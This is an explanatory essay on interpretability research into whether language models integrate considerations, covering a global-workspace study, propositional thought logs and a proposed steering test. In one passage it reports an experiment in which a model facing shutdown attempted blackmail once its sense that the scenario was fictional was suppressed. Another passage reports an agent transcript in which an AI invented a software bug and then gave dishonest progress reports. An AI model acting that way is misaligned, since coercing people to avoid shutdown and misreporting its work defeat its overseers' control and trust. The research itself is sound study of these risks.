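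The researchers tested this explanation by activating a feature for making bombs as soon as the model had written the word, which could make it refuse at once. Activating more general features for bombs never made refusal the most likely reply. So the model seems to have represented the relevant ideas without combining them. A model advising on the bridge could likewise represent both the closure and the ambulances without representing that the closure would stop the ambulances.

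These results show that such processes occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes. Even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### A shared workspace

A model can weigh considerations against each other only if they can affect the same decision, so it matters whether models have a place where different pieces of information come together. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, many specialised processes in the brain run separately, and a small part of their results enters a shared workspace that all of them can draw on.

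Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by looking for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$. The researchers calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

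which is the average effect of a small change in these activations on the final layer, at the same position or a later one ($t' \geq t$). They averaged over a thousand texts, so the result reflects what the model generally tends to do and not its response to one prompt. From $J_\ell$ they obtained a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

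For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 similar prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

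A single swap could also change the answers to several questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Most failures occurred when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, perhaps because the model represents some concepts in a form that the lens misses.

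The workspace is not involved in everything a model does. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question or instruction about it, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" only in the activations for that question or instruction. The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Suppressing the ten most active concepts at each position hardly affected simple classification, but a strong version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero.

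Gurnee and colleagues also showed that a probe can mislead on its own. They built probes for the unspoken middle step in 90 questions and split each probe into a part inside the workspace and a remainder. The workspace part usually accounted for only 10–15% of the variation in the probe. Swapping that part changed 61% of the answers as predicted, while swapping the remainder changed 28%. When the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the workspace, swapping it changed only 6%. Most of what these probes detected therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

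These findings make integration in a language model more plausible, because they show a common format that many different operations can use. But considerations can share a format without being weighed together. The workspace also seems small. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six of them at a time, though it could hold many more words if they were related. A council report might easily contain more than six unrelated considerations.

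### Representations that affect decisions

Some of their other experiments come closer to deliberation because they involve choices. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The lens had shown words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the scenario, so the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so recognising that the scenario was artificial had influenced its behaviour. There were other influences too, because in most of the altered runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

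In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin a reply by choosing the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared much more strongly in the lens than when the model had to begin with its preferred option or with a factual error. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. A model can therefore argue fluently for one side while showing an internal sign of conflict that a reader never sees. That sign alone doesn't show that the model had weighed the two options, since a habit of preferring one of them could also produce it.

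A third experiment tested whether ethical concepts affected honesty. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on relevant principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then gave it transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug, and asked the model for a progress report without asking for reflections. On a scale from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest), training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. So the improvement depended largely on concepts that training had added to the workspace. It is less clear whether the model weighed honesty against anything, such as a wish to look successful.

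### From concepts to reasons

A list of active concepts doesn't show how they are related. If the lens shows "ambulance", "bridge" and "close", the model might be representing that ambulances need the bridge, or that an ambulance is close to it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describing their current picture as a "bag of concepts".

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to identify whole propositions, because a system with "kill" and "humans" active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to the proposition. It could believe the proposition, want it to be true or merely suppose it for the sake of argument, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. For example, a model that judges that a bridge will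 collapse is in a very different state from one that has the collapse as a goal.

Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For the bridge, it might look like this:

- **Judgement:** ambulances use the bridge to reach the hospital.
- **Judgement:** closing the bridge would delay them.
- **Goal:** people reach the hospital quickly.
- **Recommendation:** keep one lane open.

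He also suggests logging reasons by linking an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first plays a substantial role in producing the second. That would be much better evidence of deliberation than a list of concepts. But a causal link could be accidental, as it was for the councillor who voted to keep a lane open because the word "ambulances" reminded her of her father's illness. Researchers would also have to check that the link depended on how the first attitude bore on the second.

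Nobody can yet produce such a log reliably. With one method, researchers locate the activations that lead a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then edit the model to produce "Rome" instead. The edited model also generates advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit changed something like a belief. But if a prompt mentions a tower in Rome, the model's output doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a person's belief about where the tower is.

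These methods also usually require researchers to specify the proposition in advance. A researcher who tests for ambulances, cracks and the repair bill will miss any consideration she hasn't thought of. Newer probes can combine names with places to recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy", so researchers don't need a separate probe for each fact. Chalmers considers this promising but still far from an open-ended log.

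A deeper difficulty is that researchers can't translate activations into attitudes without a theory of what makes an internal state mean one thing and not another, and no complete theory exists. Chalmers partly avoids the debate about whether models have minds by using a broad notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat has a goal. This makes the project easier to pursue, but a successful log wouldn't answer Keshet's objection that the states mean nothing to the model itself.

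Chalmers places a network's active judgements in its activations, which counts against Gottlieb and colleagues' view that a model's beliefs would all be in its weights.

### A proposed test of integration

The experiments above mostly change one representation at a time. To test whether a model integrates two opposed considerations, researchers could change both. In the bridge example, the risk of collapse is a reason to close the bridge, and the ambulances are a reason to keep it open. Each reason should also affect how much the other counts. If the deck could give way under a heavy vehicle, it isn't safe for ambulances either, so they are a weaker reason to keep the bridge open.

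A test could proceed as follows:

1. Find the directions that represent each consideration, using texts about other subjects, so that they don't merely pick up the wording of this case.
2. Write down how the recommendation should change if the model integrates the two.
3. Leave the question unchanged, and weaken the two representations separately and then together.
4. Compare the recommendations.

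| Recommendations to close (invented numbers) | Ambulances intact | Ambulances weakened | Odds of closure multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collapse intact | 80% | 85% | 1.4 |
| Risk of collapse weakened | 20% | 60% | 6 |

Weakening the ambulance consideration makes little difference when the risk is intact, because the ambulances already counted for little, but a large difference when the risk is weakened too. If the model gave each consideration a fixed weight, weakening this one would multiply the odds of closure by 1.4 in both rows, so closure in the second row would rise from 20% to only about 26%.

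The researcher should also weaken random directions by the same amount, to check whether any disturbance of that size changes the recommendation. She should use probes to confirm that weakening one consideration left the other in place. Later layers might restore the consideration she weakened, so she would have to keep suppressing it there, as Gurnee and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

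She could then add to the question that ambulances are light enough to cross safely. The ambulances should count for much more even when the risk is intact, so the two multipliers should move closer together. If they didn't, the first result might only show that the model tends to ignore other considerations whenever a text mentions danger.

A researcher can run a similar comparison by editing the question, as with the cost overrun on the new bridge. Editing the activations instead keeps the words the same, so a difference can't come from a change in wording. The main disadvantage is that altered activations may put the model into states that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

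### Which results would count, and for which models

Philosophers could accept the result of such a test and still disagree about whether the model had weighed anything. On Buckner's account, the result would be good evidence of inference, because the context changed what a cue meant. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also want sentence-like representations and a rule that applies regardless of subject matter. Boghossian would look for a representation of one thing as a reason for another, such as the thought that the ambulances' need is a reason to keep the bridge open.

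Evidence from inside a model can help show whether it meets these further requirements. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained on simple computer programs that learnt to follow chains of variables whatever their names or values, which is close to a rule that ignores subject matter. A model may also have such a rule without reliably following it. Millière and Buckner report evidence that language models form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion.

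Findings from the tasks about spiders and state capitals may also not extend to contested questions. Those tasks have a known middle step, so researchers know what to look for and which answer a swap should produce. There is no single correct way to reach a recommendation about a bridge. A model might produce one without using the workspace if its training included enough examples of unsafe bridges, much as the experienced engineer gives her verdict at a glance. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will involve the workspace.

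A model may also do part of its weighing in its written reasoning. Suppressing the workspace hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance on mathematics much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. A model that reasons about the bridge for several pages might compare two considerations early, write down the result and read it back later. Somebody who examined only the activations just before the recommendation would miss that comparison, so researchers need to combine internal tests with tests that alter the written reasoning.

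Most researchers can't run these experiments on the strongest models, because companies keep the weights private. Anthropic's own staff did the work on Claude. Outside experts commented on the workspace study, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory behind it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the report was still changing during their exchanges with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication. Anyone can try the lens on an open model, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. An outsider could therefore run the proposed test today, but not on the closed model that a council is most likely to consult.
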